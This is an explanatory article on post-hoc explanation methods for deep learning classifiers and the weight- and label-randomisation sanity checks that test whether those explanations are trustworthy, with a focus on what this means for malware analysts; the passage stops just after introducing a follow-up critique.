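# Sanity checks for explanations of deep learning classifiers, and whether security analysts can trust them

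## What post-hoc explanations are and why security analysts want them

When an analyst runs an Android app through a learned malware detector, the detector returns a verdict, such as "malicious", and usually a score, but no reasons. A post-hoc explanation is an attempt to supply reasons for a trained model's decision. A program computes it after training, without changing the model. Most such explanations are ranked lists of the app's properties. Fan, Wei and colleagues (2020) give one in *Can We Trust Your Explanations?* for an app that their detector judged malicious. The top-ranked property is a call that reads the phone subscriber's identity number, followed by a request to start whenever the phone boots, a call that reads the device's identifier, and permission to read text messages.

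An analyst who knows Android malware can work with a list like that if it accurately describes the detector. But five explanation methods gave five different lists for this app, and some methods for explaining image classifiers produce nearly the same picture whether or not the model has learned anything. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) proposed sanity checks for the second problem. These checks destroy what the model has learned and measure whether the explanation changes.

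The question matters in practice because such detectors now run in daily operations. In *Why Is SHAP Not a Reliable Standalone Explanation Framework for Malware Detection?*, Mohseni, Raff and Gaur (2026) describe security pipelines that screen Windows programs with deep neural networks and gradient-boosted trees (models that add up the outputs of many small decision trees). Post-hoc explanation is standard in these pipelines, and SHAP, one of the methods below, is the most widely adopted. Raff works at the security company CrowdStrike, so the description comes partly from inside the industry. They write that an analyst may have to triage an alert, justify a quarantine or audit a model before deployment, and that a score alone doesn't help with any of these tasks.

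An analyst in a security operations centre also faces hundreds or thousands of alerts, according to *Cybersecurity is the True Frontier for Generative AI Success or Failure* (2026), and after confirming one must still keep the intruder from coming back and get the vulnerability patched. In *SoK*, a review of explanations in security, Bhusal, Veerabhadran and colleagues (2022) give the example of a port scan, in which an attacker probes a machine for open entry points. If the explanation for the alert points to many short connections with few successful logins, it matches what the analyst knows about such attacks. Designers of a detector can also use explanations to find out whether it relies on properties of malware or on accidents of the training data.

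Some recent systems use a language model to write the final explanation. *Accuracy and Efficiency Trade-Offs in LLM-Based Malware Detection and Explanation* (2025) combines SHAP on a tree-based detector with language models that put the detector's reasons into sentences. *Evaluating Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Explainable Malware Analysis* (2026) starts from the problem that VirusTotal, a service that checks files with many anti-virus scanners, provides labels and behavioural traces that do not explain what the attacker wanted. A well-written explanation does not correct a wrong attribution, and may well make the error harder to notice.

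### Terms

A classifier is a function that takes an input and returns a score for each class. The input is a vector $x=(x_1,\dots,x_d)$ of features, the numbers that describe the object. For an Android app, many features are binary, such as one that is 1 if the app requests a certain permission and 0 if it does not. The logit, written $f(x)$ here, is the raw score for a class before the network converts its scores into probabilities. The gradient of the logit is the vector of partial derivatives $\partial f/\partial x_i$, each of which measures how fast the logit changes as feature $i$ changes and the others stay fixed.

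An attribution is an explanation that gives each feature a number for its contribution to the output. An attribution drawn over an image is called a saliency map. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) explain in *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* that so many methods exist because one prediction must be divided among $d$ unknown contributions, and infinitely many divisions fit. Each method adds its own assumptions to pick one.

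An explanation is faithful if it reflects what the model actually computes, and plausible if it looks right to a person. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) gives an example of an explanation that seems faithful but not plausible. A classifier trained to separate newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism reached 94% accuracy on posts it had not seen, but the explanation for one post rested on the words "Posting", "Host" and "Re". "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training posts, and 99% of those were in the atheism class, so the classifier had probably learned an artefact, meaning a feature that predicts the label in a dataset but has nothing to do with the real task. The implausible explanation was valuable because it exposed this problem. An analyst is in more danger from an explanation that is plausible but unfaithful, such as a sensible list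 of text-message permissions for a detector that actually relies on something else.

To be completely faithful, an explanation would have to describe the whole model. Ribeiro and colleagues therefore settle for local faithfulness, which means the explanation matches the model's behaviour near the input being explained. Even a faithful attribution describes the detector, and the malware only indirectly. *EGAMA-RC* (2026), which proposes a system for sorting suspicious memory contents, warns against treating SHAP or LIME output as causal proof. Its system handles a sample differently when the explanation is unstable.

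### White-box methods

White-box explanation methods read the model's weights or gradients, while black-box methods only query the model with altered inputs. Warnecke, Arp and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods for Deep Learning in Security*, observe that a company running its own detector usually has access to the network, so it can use white-box methods. An outsider who audits a remote service can only query the model. Gradient methods also need a model with a useful gradient, which an ensemble of decision trees lacks because its output changes in steps.

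The simplest white-box method reports the gradient itself, $\partial f/\partial x_i$, for each feature. It can miss a feature that changed the output. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) demonstrates this with a one-input network, $f(x)=1-\mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$. ReLU, the most common building block of such networks, returns a positive number unchanged and turns a negative one into 0. As $x$ goes from 0 to 2, the output rises from 0 to 1 and stays flat from $x=1$ onwards. The gradient at $x=2$ is 0, so the method gives $x$ no credit, even though $x$ alone raised the output from 0 to 1.

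Gradient times input multiplies each partial derivative by the feature's value, $x_i\,\partial f/\partial x_i$, so a feature with the value 0 gets an attribution of 0. In the one-input example, the attribution at $x=2$ is still 0 because the gradient there is 0.

Integrated gradients, the method that Sundararajan and colleagues put forward, removes this fault by starting from a reference input $x'$, which stands for "feature absent" and is often all zeros. It collects the gradient along the straight line from $x'$ to $x$:

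$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x)=(x_i-x'_i)\int_0^1\frac{\partial f\bigl(x'+\alpha(x-x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

In the example with $x'=0$, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second. The integral is therefore one half, and multiplying it by $x-x'=2$ gives 1, which equals the change in the output. In general, the attributions sum to $f(x)-f(x')$ because, by the chain rule, the integrands, each multiplied by its $x_i-x'_i$, add up to the rate at which $f$ changes along the line. Software approximates the integral with a sum over about 20 to 300 points.

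SmoothGrad addresses a different problem, the speckled look of gradient maps. It adds random noise to the input $N$ times and averages the explanations, $\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n}E(x+g_n)$, where $E$ is the underlying method and each $g_n$ is drawn from a normal distribution. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) shows that code that averages gradients with their signs computes the exact gradient of a blurred version of the model. Code that averages absolute values does not compute the gradient of any blurred model.

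Guided backpropagation changes how the signal travels backwards through the network. An ordinary gradient passes a ReLU unit if the unit was active for this input. Guided backpropagation also requires the returning signal to be positive:

$$R^{l}=\mathbf{1}[R^{l+1}>0]\;\mathbf{1}[f^{l}>0]\;R^{l+1}$$

Here $R^l$ is the signal at layer $l$, $f^l$ is the layer's activation, and each bracket is 1 when its condition holds and 0 otherwise. The method produces crisp pictures, but Wang and colleagues remark that it cannot identify negative influence on the output, so an analyst looking for evidence that a file is harmless would miss it.

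Grad-CAM works only on convolutional networks, which slide small filters across an image or a sequence. The last convolutional layer produces a set of coarse maps $A^k$, each showing where one learned pattern occurs. Grad-CAM gives each map a weight $\alpha_k$, which is the gradient of the class logit with respect to the map, averaged over all positions. It then displays the heatmap $\mathrm{ReLU}\bigl(\sum_k\alpha_kA^k\bigr)$. Guided Grad-CAM multiplies this heatmap and the guided backpropagation map pixel by pixel.

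Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts with the output score and hands it back layer by layer, keeping the total constant. Unit $i$ receives from each unit $j$ above it a share in proportion to what it sent up:

$$R_i=\sum_j\frac{a_iw_{ij}}{\sum_k a_kw_{kj}}\,R_j$$

where $a_i$ is the unit's activation and $w_{ij}$ the weight between the two. The common variant ε-LRP adds a small constant to the denominator to avoid division by something near zero. DeepLIFT, a close relative, passes back the difference from a reference input instead of the score itself. On ReLU networks without additive constants, ε-LRP and gradient times input give the same answer, an equivalence that Adebayo and colleagues take from earlier work. A test that one of them fails on such a network therefore counts against both.

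### A linear detector worked through

A toy detector has three binary features and the logit $f(x)=2x_1+x_2-1.5x_3-1$. Here $x_1=1$ if the app asks to send text messages, $x_2=1$ if it starts when the phone boots, and $x_3=1$ if it has a settings screen, as harmless apps usually do. The app being examined has the first two features but not the third, so $x=(1,1,0)$ and $f(x)=2$.

The gradient of a linear model is its weight vector $w$ at every point, so integrated gradients reduces to $(x_i-x'_i)\,w_i$. The table uses two reference inputs $x'$: all zeros, with a logit of −1, and a typical harmless app, $(0,1,1)$, with a logit of −1.5.

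| Feature | Gradient | Gradient times input | Integrated gradients, all-zero reference | Integrated gradients, harmless-app reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sends text messages (present) | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Starts at boot (present) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Settings screen (absent) | −1.5 | 0 | 0 | 1.5 |
| Sum | 1.5 | 3 | 3 | 3.5 |

The plain gradient depends only on the detector, so it would be the same for any other app. The two columns of integrated gradients have the correct sums, $2-(-1)=3$ and $2-(-1.5)=3.5$. Adebayo and colleagues' formula for the linear case, $(x-x')\,w/2$, has an extra factor of one half, which would halve these sums.

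The last two columns are both correct, but they differ because each compares the app with something different. Starting at boot counts towards the verdict when the app is compared with an empty app, and the missing settings screen counts for nothing. When the comparison is with a typical harmless app, only the missing settings screen counts towards the verdict.

When features act together, the credit each one receives can depend on the reference input. Sarpong and Commey use the model $f(x)=x_1x_2$ at the input $(1,1)$, which can be read as a detector that flags an app only if it both reads messages and connects to the internet. Integrated gradients gives each feature one half from the reference $(0,0)$, but gives everything to the second feature from the reference $(1,0)$. They conclude that every attribution method makes assumptions and that studies should report them.

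### Black-box methods

LIME, the method of Ribeiro and colleagues, imitates the model near one input with something simpler. It makes many altered copies $z$ of the input by switching off randomly chosen features, asks the model for its output on each, and fits a linear model $g$ to the answers:

$$\arg\min_{g}\;\sum_{z}\pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z)-g(z')\bigr)^2+\Omega(g)$$

The vector $z'$ records which features are present, the weight $\pi_x(z)$ shrinks as $z$ moves away from $x$, and $\Omega$ penalises the complexity of $g$, in practice by capping its number of features. The coefficients of $g$ are the attribution. In 2016, computing an explanation with 5,000 samples took under three seconds on a laptop for a forest of 1,000 trees, and about ten minutes per image for a large image network.

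SHAP, from Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, borrows a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players. The features are the players and the model's output is the payoff. Let them join in random order, and credit each with the average change it brings on arrival:

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr]$$

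Here $N$ is the set of all $d$ features, and $v(S)$ is the model's expected output when only the features in $S$ are known. Lundberg and Lee prove that, for a given $v$, no other additive attribution satisfies all three of these conditions. The attributions plus a constant base value must sum to the model's output, a missing feature must have zero attribution, and a feature's attribution must not fall if the model changes so that the feature contributes more.

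The exact sum runs over $2^d$ subsets. KernelSHAP estimates it with a regression like LIME's that gives a sample with $k$ features switched on the weight $(d-1)/\bigl(\binom{d}{k}k(d-k)\bigr)$. KernelSHAP is a black-box method, while faster versions, such as TreeSHAP for tree ensembles, use the model's internals. On a linear model with independent features, SHAP gives $w_i(x_i-\mathbb{E}[x_i])$, the same result as integrated gradients with the average input as reference. If 10% of apps in the toy example send text messages, 60% start at boot and 80% have a settings screen, the three attributions are 1.8, 0.4 and 1.2.

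On other models the two methods can disagree. For $f(x)=\min(x_1,x_2)$ with input $(1,3)$ and reference $(0,0)$, integrated gradients gives all the credit to $x_1$, while the Shapley rule splits it evenly between $x_1$ and $x_2$. Sundararajan and colleagues say that preferring one answer over the other is somewhat subjective.

SHAP users also have to decide what "known" means in $v(S)$. Interventional SHAP fills in the unknown features with values from other inputs, even if those values don't fit the known ones. Conditional SHAP averages only over inputs that share the known values. The two agree when the features are independent, but the features of a computer program seldom are.

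LEMNA, which Guo and colleagues designed for security in 2018, replaces LIME's single linear model with a weighted mixture of $K$ linear models, $\sum_{j=1}^{K}\pi_j(\beta_j\cdot x+\epsilon_j)$, where $\pi_j$ are the mixing weights, $\beta_j$ the coefficients and $\epsilon_j$ random noise. The mixture can follow a curved decision boundary. A fused lasso penalty keeps the coefficients of neighbouring features close to each other, on the assumption that adjacent instructions in a program are related.

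The remaining two methods return rules instead of numbers. *Anchors* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2018) searches for a condition $A$ that holds for the input and almost always keeps the prediction the same, such as "sends text messages and has no settings screen". At least a chosen share of the altered inputs that satisfy $A$ must get the same prediction as the original. The method keeps the qualifying rule that covers the most altered inputs. *Local Rule-Based Explanations of Black Box Decision Systems* (Guidotti, Pedreschi and Monreale, 2018) introduces LORE, which uses a genetic algorithm to generate similar inputs, some with the same label as the original and some with a different one, and trains a small decision tree on them. The tree yields a rule for the decision and counterfactual rules that describe which changes would reverse it.

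### What sets security apart

Researchers developed and tested many of these methods on photographs, and programs differ from photographs in ways that affect every formula above. App features are mostly discrete. For example, an app either requests a permission or does not. But a gradient measures the effect of a tiny change, and integrated gradients passes through points such as $(0.5, 0.5, 0)$ that correspond to no app. Black-box methods use only whole features but combine them in ways that no working program would.

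Mohseni and colleagues study this problem in Windows programs, where byte statistics, text strings, headers and imported functions all come from one file. Packing, which compresses or encrypts a program's contents, changes many of these features at once. Suppose a detector uses one feature and the dataset contains $m-1$ others that carry exactly the same information. In each ordering of the features, conditional SHAP gives all the credit to whichever of these $m$ comes first, because it reveals the rest. Each comes first in $1/m$ of the orderings, so each gets $1/m$ of the credit, including the ones the detector never uses.

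They tried this on EMBER-2018, a public dataset of features from Windows programs, by adding exact copies of features. When they added one copy of each of 20 features, the originals lost 49.5% of their attribution, compared with a predicted 50%, and detection was as good as before. The experiment is weaker evidence than the proof because a tree ensemble trained with the copies present can split on a copy as readily as on the original, so some of the attribution that moved to the copies may reflect the detector's actual use of them.

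Input length varies widely among the four systems that Warnecke and colleagues examined. One reads 135 features of a PDF document, another reads snippets of source code cut to 50 tokens, and a third reads the raw bytecode of entire Android apps, which can have up to 530,000 features. Their comparisons assume an analyst who looks at the top ten features. An explanation that spreads its weight over thousands of instructions may be faithful but useless to an analyst with a queue of alerts.

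A malware author wants the detector to fail and may also try to make the explanation fail, for instance by crafting a file that draws the analyst's attention to harmless code. Bhusal and colleagues also warn that an attacker can use explanations to reconstruct large parts of a dataset. Detection errors can do serious damage, since a missed infection leaves an intruder inside and a false alarm can shut down software that people need. A wrong explanation can also send the repair work to the wrong part of a program.

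In a photograph of a bird, a person can at least see whether the highlighted area lies on the bird. An analyst can't make that check on a run of bytecode instructions such as `invoke-virtual`, `move-result-object` and `if-eqz`. Warnecke and colleagues show a passage of bytecode in which LRP marks a few instructions and LEMNA marks them all, and reading the passage doesn't show which of the two is faithful. Adebayo and colleagues found visual inspection a poor guide even for images, but without it analysts depend on tests that produce a number.

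## Replacing the model's weights with random ones

The weights of a neural network hold everything it has learned from its training data. In the parameter randomisation test, Adebayo and colleagues overwrite those weights and measure how much the explanation changes. The procedure has four steps:

1. Compute the explanation $E(f_\theta,x)$ of an input $x$ for the trained network, whose weights are $\theta$.
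2. Replace some or all of the weights with random numbers $\theta'$ and leave the architecture as it is.
3. Compute the explanation $E(f_{\theta'},x)$ of the same input for the damaged network.
4. Score how similar the two explanations are, and average the score over many inputs.

If the similarity stays high, the method produces much the same explanation for a trained network as for one with random weights, so it can't help anyone find a fault in what the network learned. If the similarity drops, the explanation depends on the weights in some way.

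Suppose we replace the linear toy detector's weights, $(2, 1, -1.5)$, with the random values $(-0.3, 0.8, 0.5)$. The gradient explanation is just the list of weights, so it changes completely. For the app $x=(1,1,0)$, gradient times input goes from $(2,1,0)$ to $(-0.3,0.8,0)$. The third attribution stays 0, as it would under any weights, because the app has no settings screen. Much of the later argument about the test depends on zeros like this one.

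There are two ways to carry out step 2. In cascading randomisation, the experimenter randomises the output layer first, then adds one layer at a time towards the input until no trained weights remain. In independent randomisation, the experimenter randomises a single layer, keeps the trained weights everywhere else, and repeats this for each layer. The cascade shows how an explanation changes as more of the network is randomised, while the independent version shows how much it depends on any one layer.

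The first step of a cascade can ruin the classifier. *Keeping Parts Honest* (2026) reports this for an image transformer that identifies bird species. Randomizing only its class prototypes, the learned vectors that stand for the classes, cut its accuracy from 92.0% to 1.5%. The rank correlation between the old and new explanations fell from 1 to 0 at the same step. If a method's explanations barely change at that step, they do not describe the classifier's decision.

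### Networks and similarity measures

The 2018 experiments on photographs used Inception v3, an image classifier trained on ImageNet. Its top five predictions include the right class for 93.9% of test images. Adebayo and colleagues randomised its filter weights, additive constants and normalisation parameters block by block, in 17 steps.

The tests also used two small networks, each trained on MNIST (handwritten digits) and on Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing). One, a convolutional network, reached 99.2% accuracy on the digits. The other, with three fully connected layers, reached 98.7%. The new weights came from a normal distribution centred on 0 with its extremes cut off, and a uniform distribution gave the same results.

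Four measures of similarity went into the comparison:

- Rank correlation with signs orders the pixels from the most negative attribution to the most positive and correlates the two orderings. It is 1 for identical orderings and about 0 for unrelated ones.
- Rank correlation without signs does the same after taking absolute values, so strong evidence for a class and strong evidence against it both rank high.
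- Structural similarity compares the two maps one small window at a time, on their average brightness, their contrast, and whether light and dark fall in the same places.
- The last measure divides each map into cells of 16 by 16 pixels, makes a histogram for each cell of the directions in which brightness changes, and correlates the histograms. It responds to outlines.

Adebayo and colleagues compared the gradient maps of 50 ImageNet images with random noise to see what unrelated maps would score. All four similarity measures gave scores within 0.002 of zero. This baseline applies only to noise, because two maps of the same photograph may resemble each other for reasons unrelated to the weights. Researchers have disagreed about which measure to use ever since. *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2024) proposes a version of the test that replaces similarity scores with a measure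 of how much more complex the explanation becomes after full randomisation.

### What changed and what stayed the same

Gradient maps and Grad-CAM heatmaps both changed as the cascade proceeded, and Adebayo and colleagues count both methods as passing. But Grad-CAM doesn't pass on every measure. Its structural similarity scores for Inception v3 were among the highest, clustered with those of the two methods that failed.

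The maps from guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM hardly changed on any of the networks or datasets, however much of the network was random and whichever single layer was replaced. In one example, Adebayo and colleagues took a network trained to estimate children's ages from X-rays of their bones and computed the guided backpropagation map for one X-ray. They then replaced all the network's weights with random ones and computed the map again. The two maps are virtually indistinguishable, so a doctor would see a crisp, anatomically sensible picture even when it came from a network with random weights. The maps also look much like the output of an edge detector, a program that outlines the objects in an image without any training.

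Methods related to guided backpropagation also fail. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) repeated the cascade with a wider range of methods on VGG-16, an older ImageNet classifier. Guided backpropagation, DeconvNet, Deep Taylor, PatternNet, PatternAttribution and one variant of LRP were insensitive to the weights of the higher layers. All six change the rule for passing the signal backwards through the network.

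For integrated gradients and gradient times input, the result depended on whether the comparison kept the plus and minus signs of the explanation's values. In the paper's main example, a photograph of a junco, the bird's shape was still visible in both maps after several blocks of Inception v3 had become random. Rank correlation without signs stayed high, as did the two measures that respond to structure, but rank correlation with signs fell to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were random.

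### The dispute over signs

This disagreement is older than the main paper. In an earlier workshop paper, *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) used only rank correlation, ignoring signs. They concluded that random and trained networks produce similar explanations. Even the plain gradient looked doubtful, because its correlation held steady through the middle blocks of Inception v3. Sundararajan and Taly (2018) replied in June with a note about that paper. They are two of the three inventors of integrated gradients, so they had a stake in the outcome, but anyone can check their argument.

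Integrated gradients with a black reference image gives every black pixel an attribution of exactly 0, whatever the model's weights, and nearly 80% of the pixels in a typical MNIST image are black. When the comparison uses absolute values, no attribution can rank below 0, so the black pixels tie for last place in the rankings from both the trained and the randomized model. This agreement raises the correlation between the two rankings.

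The toy detector has the same problem. When signs are ignored, the missing settings screen always ranks last. Under random weights, the other two features keep their order half the time, which gives a correlation of 1, and swap places the other half, which gives a correlation of 0.5. The average correlation is therefore 0.75, even though a detector with random weights has learned nothing. When signs are kept, the average is 0 if positive and negative weights are equally likely.

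For a large input there is a simple formula. If a share $z$ of the attributions is zero in both maps and the rest are unrelated positive numbers, the expected rank correlation is about

$$\rho=\frac{3z}{1+z+z^2}$$

If two maps have the same zero pixels but are otherwise unrelated, their expected rank correlation is the fraction of the variation in ranks that comes from the gap between zero and non-zero pixels. It is 0.86 when half the pixels are zero and 0.98 when 80% are. In Sundararajan and Taly's simulation, two random positive vectors with half their entries zero in the same places had a correlation above 0.8, which is consistent with the first figure.

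They then ran the cascade on 50 MNIST images and measured the correlation in three ways. Ignoring signs, the correlation over all pixels stayed near 1, as in the workshop paper. Over only the non-black pixels, still ignoring signs, it fell sharply when the output layer became random and levelled off at about 0.4. With signs included, it fell to 0.

The remaining 0.4 is explained by the factor $x_i-x'_i$ (input minus reference) in integrated gradients, which doesn't depend on the weights. Because of this factor, a brighter pixel tends to get a larger attribution from any network, trained or not. When Sundararajan and Taly multiplied MNIST images by random vectors, pairs of the resulting maps had an average correlation of 0.424.

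The main paper appeared in October 2018 with both kinds of rank correlation, and a note on the workshop paper says it addresses the reply. By then the two sides no longer disagreed about the numbers. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022), which criticises the test on other grounds, summarises the reply by saying that integrated gradients passes once the signs are kept.

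That summary is right about the numerical attributions. The signed result shows that integrated gradients depends on the model's weights, but it establishes little else. A method that gave each pixel its own brightness as its attribution, with a random sign, would also score 0. Sundararajan and Taly write that they do not show the methods to be trustworthy.

The unsigned result matters because many tools display only the strength of an attribution, and in such a display the outline of the bird or the digit remains visible after the network's weights are randomized. Sundararajan and Taly answer that a better display would show positive and negative attributions in separate colours. In their own pictures that do this, parts of a digit 8 flip from positive to negative as more layers are randomized. They concede that people look at the pictures and not at the numbers, and that how viewers interpret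 the difference needs further work.

*Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues, 2021) later tested integrated gradients on an Inception network with and without the factor $x_i-x'_i$. The image remained visible in the maps with the factor, but without it the maps looked random from the third step of the cascade onwards, and structural similarity was only about half as high. Rank correlation, computed with the signs kept, was near zero in both cases. The surviving outline therefore comes largely from the input, which the method multiplies in at the end. The averages rest on only ten images, but the result is what one would expect from the formula.

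Kokhlikyan and colleagues also ran the cascade on BERT, a language model they had trained to tell positive film reviews from negative ones. Both versions of the explanation changed thoroughly. A language model represents each word as a long list of numbers, and the word's attribution is a sum over that list, in which positive and negative terms largely cancel. Results for a method on photographs may therefore not hold for other kinds of input. They advise computing the explanation both with and without the factor and comparing the two.

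The zeros are a bigger problem for malware detectors than for digits. A detector might have 10,000 yes-or-no features, of which an app has 100. With an all-zero reference, any network gives the other 9,900 features an attribution of 0, so $z=0.99$ and the formula gives a correlation above 0.999 between a trained detector's attributions and a random one's. Integrated gradients would fail a test run this way on every app.

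Comparing only the features that the app has would fix this, and more completely than for images. Those features all have the value 1, so the factor is the same for all of them and the leftover correlation of 0.4 should also vanish. The signs are worth keeping in any case, because they show whether a feature counted as evidence that the app is malicious or that it is harmless.

In the 2020 follow-up, Adebayo and colleagues asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company that sells animal classifiers. The participants saw photographs of dogs, the predicted breeds and explanation maps from one of three methods (gradient, SmoothGrad or integrated gradients), and rated whether the classifier was ready for sale. When the classifier's top layer had random weights, they firmly rejected it because the predicted breeds were wrong, and rarely because the maps were. Most people can see when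 a dog is badly mislabeled, but an analyst with an unknown program often can't tell whether the verdict is wrong and would have to rely more on the explanation.

### Object detectors and newer networks

The 2018 experiments treated sensitivity to the weights as a property of the explanation method. Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues came to a different view in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023). An object detector draws a box around each object in a photograph and names it, so the outputs to explain are the class and the coordinates of the box. The researchers tested three detectors trained on a common set of everyday photographs: Faster R-CNN, SSD512 and the more recent EfficientDet-D0. For each, they computed guided backpropagation, integrated gradients and the SmoothGrad version of both.

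Besides measuring structural similarity, they judged the maps for 15 images by eye. Each combination of detector and method gained or lost a point for each of six visible properties, such as whether the map from the random network looked like an edge drawing, whether it contained artificial patterns, and whether its texture had changed. The highest possible score, including a bonus point, was 7, which meant the greatest sensitivity to the weights.

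| Detector | Guided backpropagation, plain and smoothed | Integrated gradients, plain and smoothed |
|---|---|---|
| EfficientDet-D0 | 7 | 7 |
| SSD512 | 5 | 5 |
| Faster R-CNN | 1 | 5 |

For two of the three detectors, the choice of explanation method made no difference to the score. Padmanabhan and colleagues conclude that how well a detector can be explained depends more on the detector than on the method, and that one should run the test separately for each combination of detector and method.

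The advice is sound, but the evidence for the conclusion is weak. The paper notes that guided backpropagation works like the plain gradient on EfficientDet-D0, which has no ReLU units. The top score there therefore repeats the finding that gradients pass the test. Faster R-CNN's low score comes partly from a checkerboard pattern that appears in the maps when its weights are random.

According to the paper's discussion of its results, all the methods pass, but according to its conclusion, only EfficientDet-D0 produces explanations that pass both this test and the one with shuffled labels. An experiment with 15 images, two basic methods and scores assigned by eye can show that the architecture matters, but it can hardly show that the architecture matters more than the method.

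*Playing the network backward* (2026) reports larger and more recent measurements for classifiers. It applies the cascade to VGG-16, ResNet-50 and the vision transformer ViT-B/16, and averages the results over 565 images. The table gives the similarity between the trained network's maps and those at the end of the cascade. The first number in each cell is the rank correlation without signs, and the second is the correlation of the brightness-direction histograms.

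| Method | VGG-16 | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.01 / 0.01 | 0.15 / 0.13 | 0.00 / 0.04 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.08 / 0.10 | 0.23 / 0.21 | 0.01 / 0.04 |
| Grad-CAM | −0.01 / 0.07 | 0.02 / 0.07 | not tested |
| Integrated gradients | 0.21 / 0.35 | 0.28 / 0.42 | 0.27 / 0.36 |
| ε-LRP | 0.34 / 0.46 | 0.25 / 0.39 | 0.17 / 0.30 |
| LIME | 0.26 / 0.86 | constant map | 0.25 / 0.86 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.08 / 0.87 | constant map | 0.13 / 0.87 |

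The main results of 2018 still hold. Correlations for gradients and Grad-CAM are close to zero, while integrated gradients keeps a good part of its structure when the comparison ignores signs. Correlations also vary by network. The gradient's is ten times higher on ResNet-50 than on VGG-16, and ε-LRP's is twice as high on VGG-16 as on the transformer. But integrated gradients stays well above the gradient on all three networks, so for classifiers the method matters at least as much as the model. Even at the end of the cascade, the normalisation layers and part of the transformer's attention mechanism keep their trained values, which may explain some of the remaining similarity.

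The black-box methods, which the 2018 paper left out, have the highest histogram scores in the table, at about 0.86, even though their rank correlations are modest. Here, LIME and KernelSHAP divide the image into patches of similar pixels and give each patch one score. The division depends only on the image, so the borders of the patches appear in the map whatever the network has learned. On ResNet-50, the random network's output no longer depended on the patches, and the maps came out blank. A detector that takes a list of permissions has no patches, so this effect should be absent. It could return in a tool that groups a program's instructions into functions and scores each function as a whole.

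New methods still fail the test. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) introduces SplitLRP, a form of LRP for networks rewritten as the difference of two convex functions. It reports that randomizing the last three layers of VGG-16 left the maps almost identical to the originals, with a rank correlation of about 1.00 and a histogram correlation of about 0.99. Only those three layers were random, so the result doesn't show that the maps are independent of the whole network, but those layers turn the detected patterns into a decision between classes.

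## Shuffling the labels and building tasks with known answers

Randomising a network's weights erases everything it has learned, including its ability to recognise an edge or a curve. The label randomisation test, the other check that Adebayo and colleagues proposed in 2018, removes only the link between inputs and labels. The experimenter permutes the training labels, so that a picture of a 3 may now carry the label 7, and trains a new network of the same architecture on them. The experimenter then explains the same test images for this network and for one trained on the true labels, and measures how similar the explanations are.

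Permuted labels follow no rule, so a network can fit them only by memorising individual examples. *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016) had shown that ordinary image networks can do this without any change to their training settings. Adebayo and colleagues trained each network until it gave the assigned label for more than 95% of its training images. On new images it did no better than guessing, which is right about one time in ten when there are ten digits.

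They illustrate the test with CT scans. Suppose someone trains a network on scans with randomly assigned diagnoses. If a method explains a scan the same way for this network as for one trained on the real diagnoses, the explanation contains nothing about how scans relate to diagnoses, because the network trained on random diagnoses had no such relation to learn.

Adebayo and colleagues show maps for a handwritten 0 from MNIST. The table combines their description of these maps with the interpretation in the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023).

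| Method | Map of the 0 after training on shuffled labels |
|---|---|
| Gradient, SmoothGrad | Changes substantially and looks random |
| Grad-CAM | Changes, and the highlighted area breaks into pieces |
| Guided backpropagation | Changes somewhat, but still marks most of the digit as positive evidence |
| Guided Grad-CAM | Fails, according to the textbook |
| Integrated gradients, gradient times input | Signs change, but the shape of the 0 remains |

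The maps in the last row lie on the digit, as a viewer would expect from a working digit classifier. As in the weight test, the outline comes largely from the input. Adebayo and colleagues warn that an analyst could take such a map for a legitimate one, although the network misclassifies about nine in ten new digits. They saw similar effects on Fashion-MNIST, where fewer pixels are black.

A method whose explanations stay the same when the labels are shuffled can't explain how inputs relate to labels. But as with random weights, a method whose explanations change may still be wrong. A program that printed new random numbers on every run would pass the test, and so would a method that used the weights but attributed predictions to the wrong features.

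A method's failure on this test also needs careful interpretation, because a network that memorises shuffled labels still learns something about its inputs. In *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?*, Maennel, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues (2020) proved for normally distributed inputs that the first layer's weights line up, on average, with the main directions in which the data vary. They found the same alignment on real images, with both random and true labels. Networks first trained on random labels also often learned a second task faster than networks trained from scratch. Networks trained on true and shuffled labels may therefore process an image similarly in their early layers, so a faithful method could produce partly similar maps for them.

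The test is now standard. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of ways to evaluate explanations, lists it along with a variant that shuffles only some of the labels. Using it for malware requires some care with the data. If two apps have identical features and the shuffle gives them opposite labels, no detector can fit both, so a detector trained on a collection full of near-copies may never reach 95% accuracy. Chance accuracy also depends on the mix of classes. If 90% of apps are harmless, a detector that has learned nothing can score 90% by calling every app harmless.

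### Two objects in one picture

An image of a single digit contains little to highlight besides the digit, so it is poorly suited to revealing differences between saliency maps. In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Yona and Greenfeld (2021) use this point to object to the weight-randomisation test. They do not cover the label-shuffling test, and they examine only two methods: the plain gradient, which had passed the weight-randomisation test in 2018, and guided backpropagation, which had failed it.

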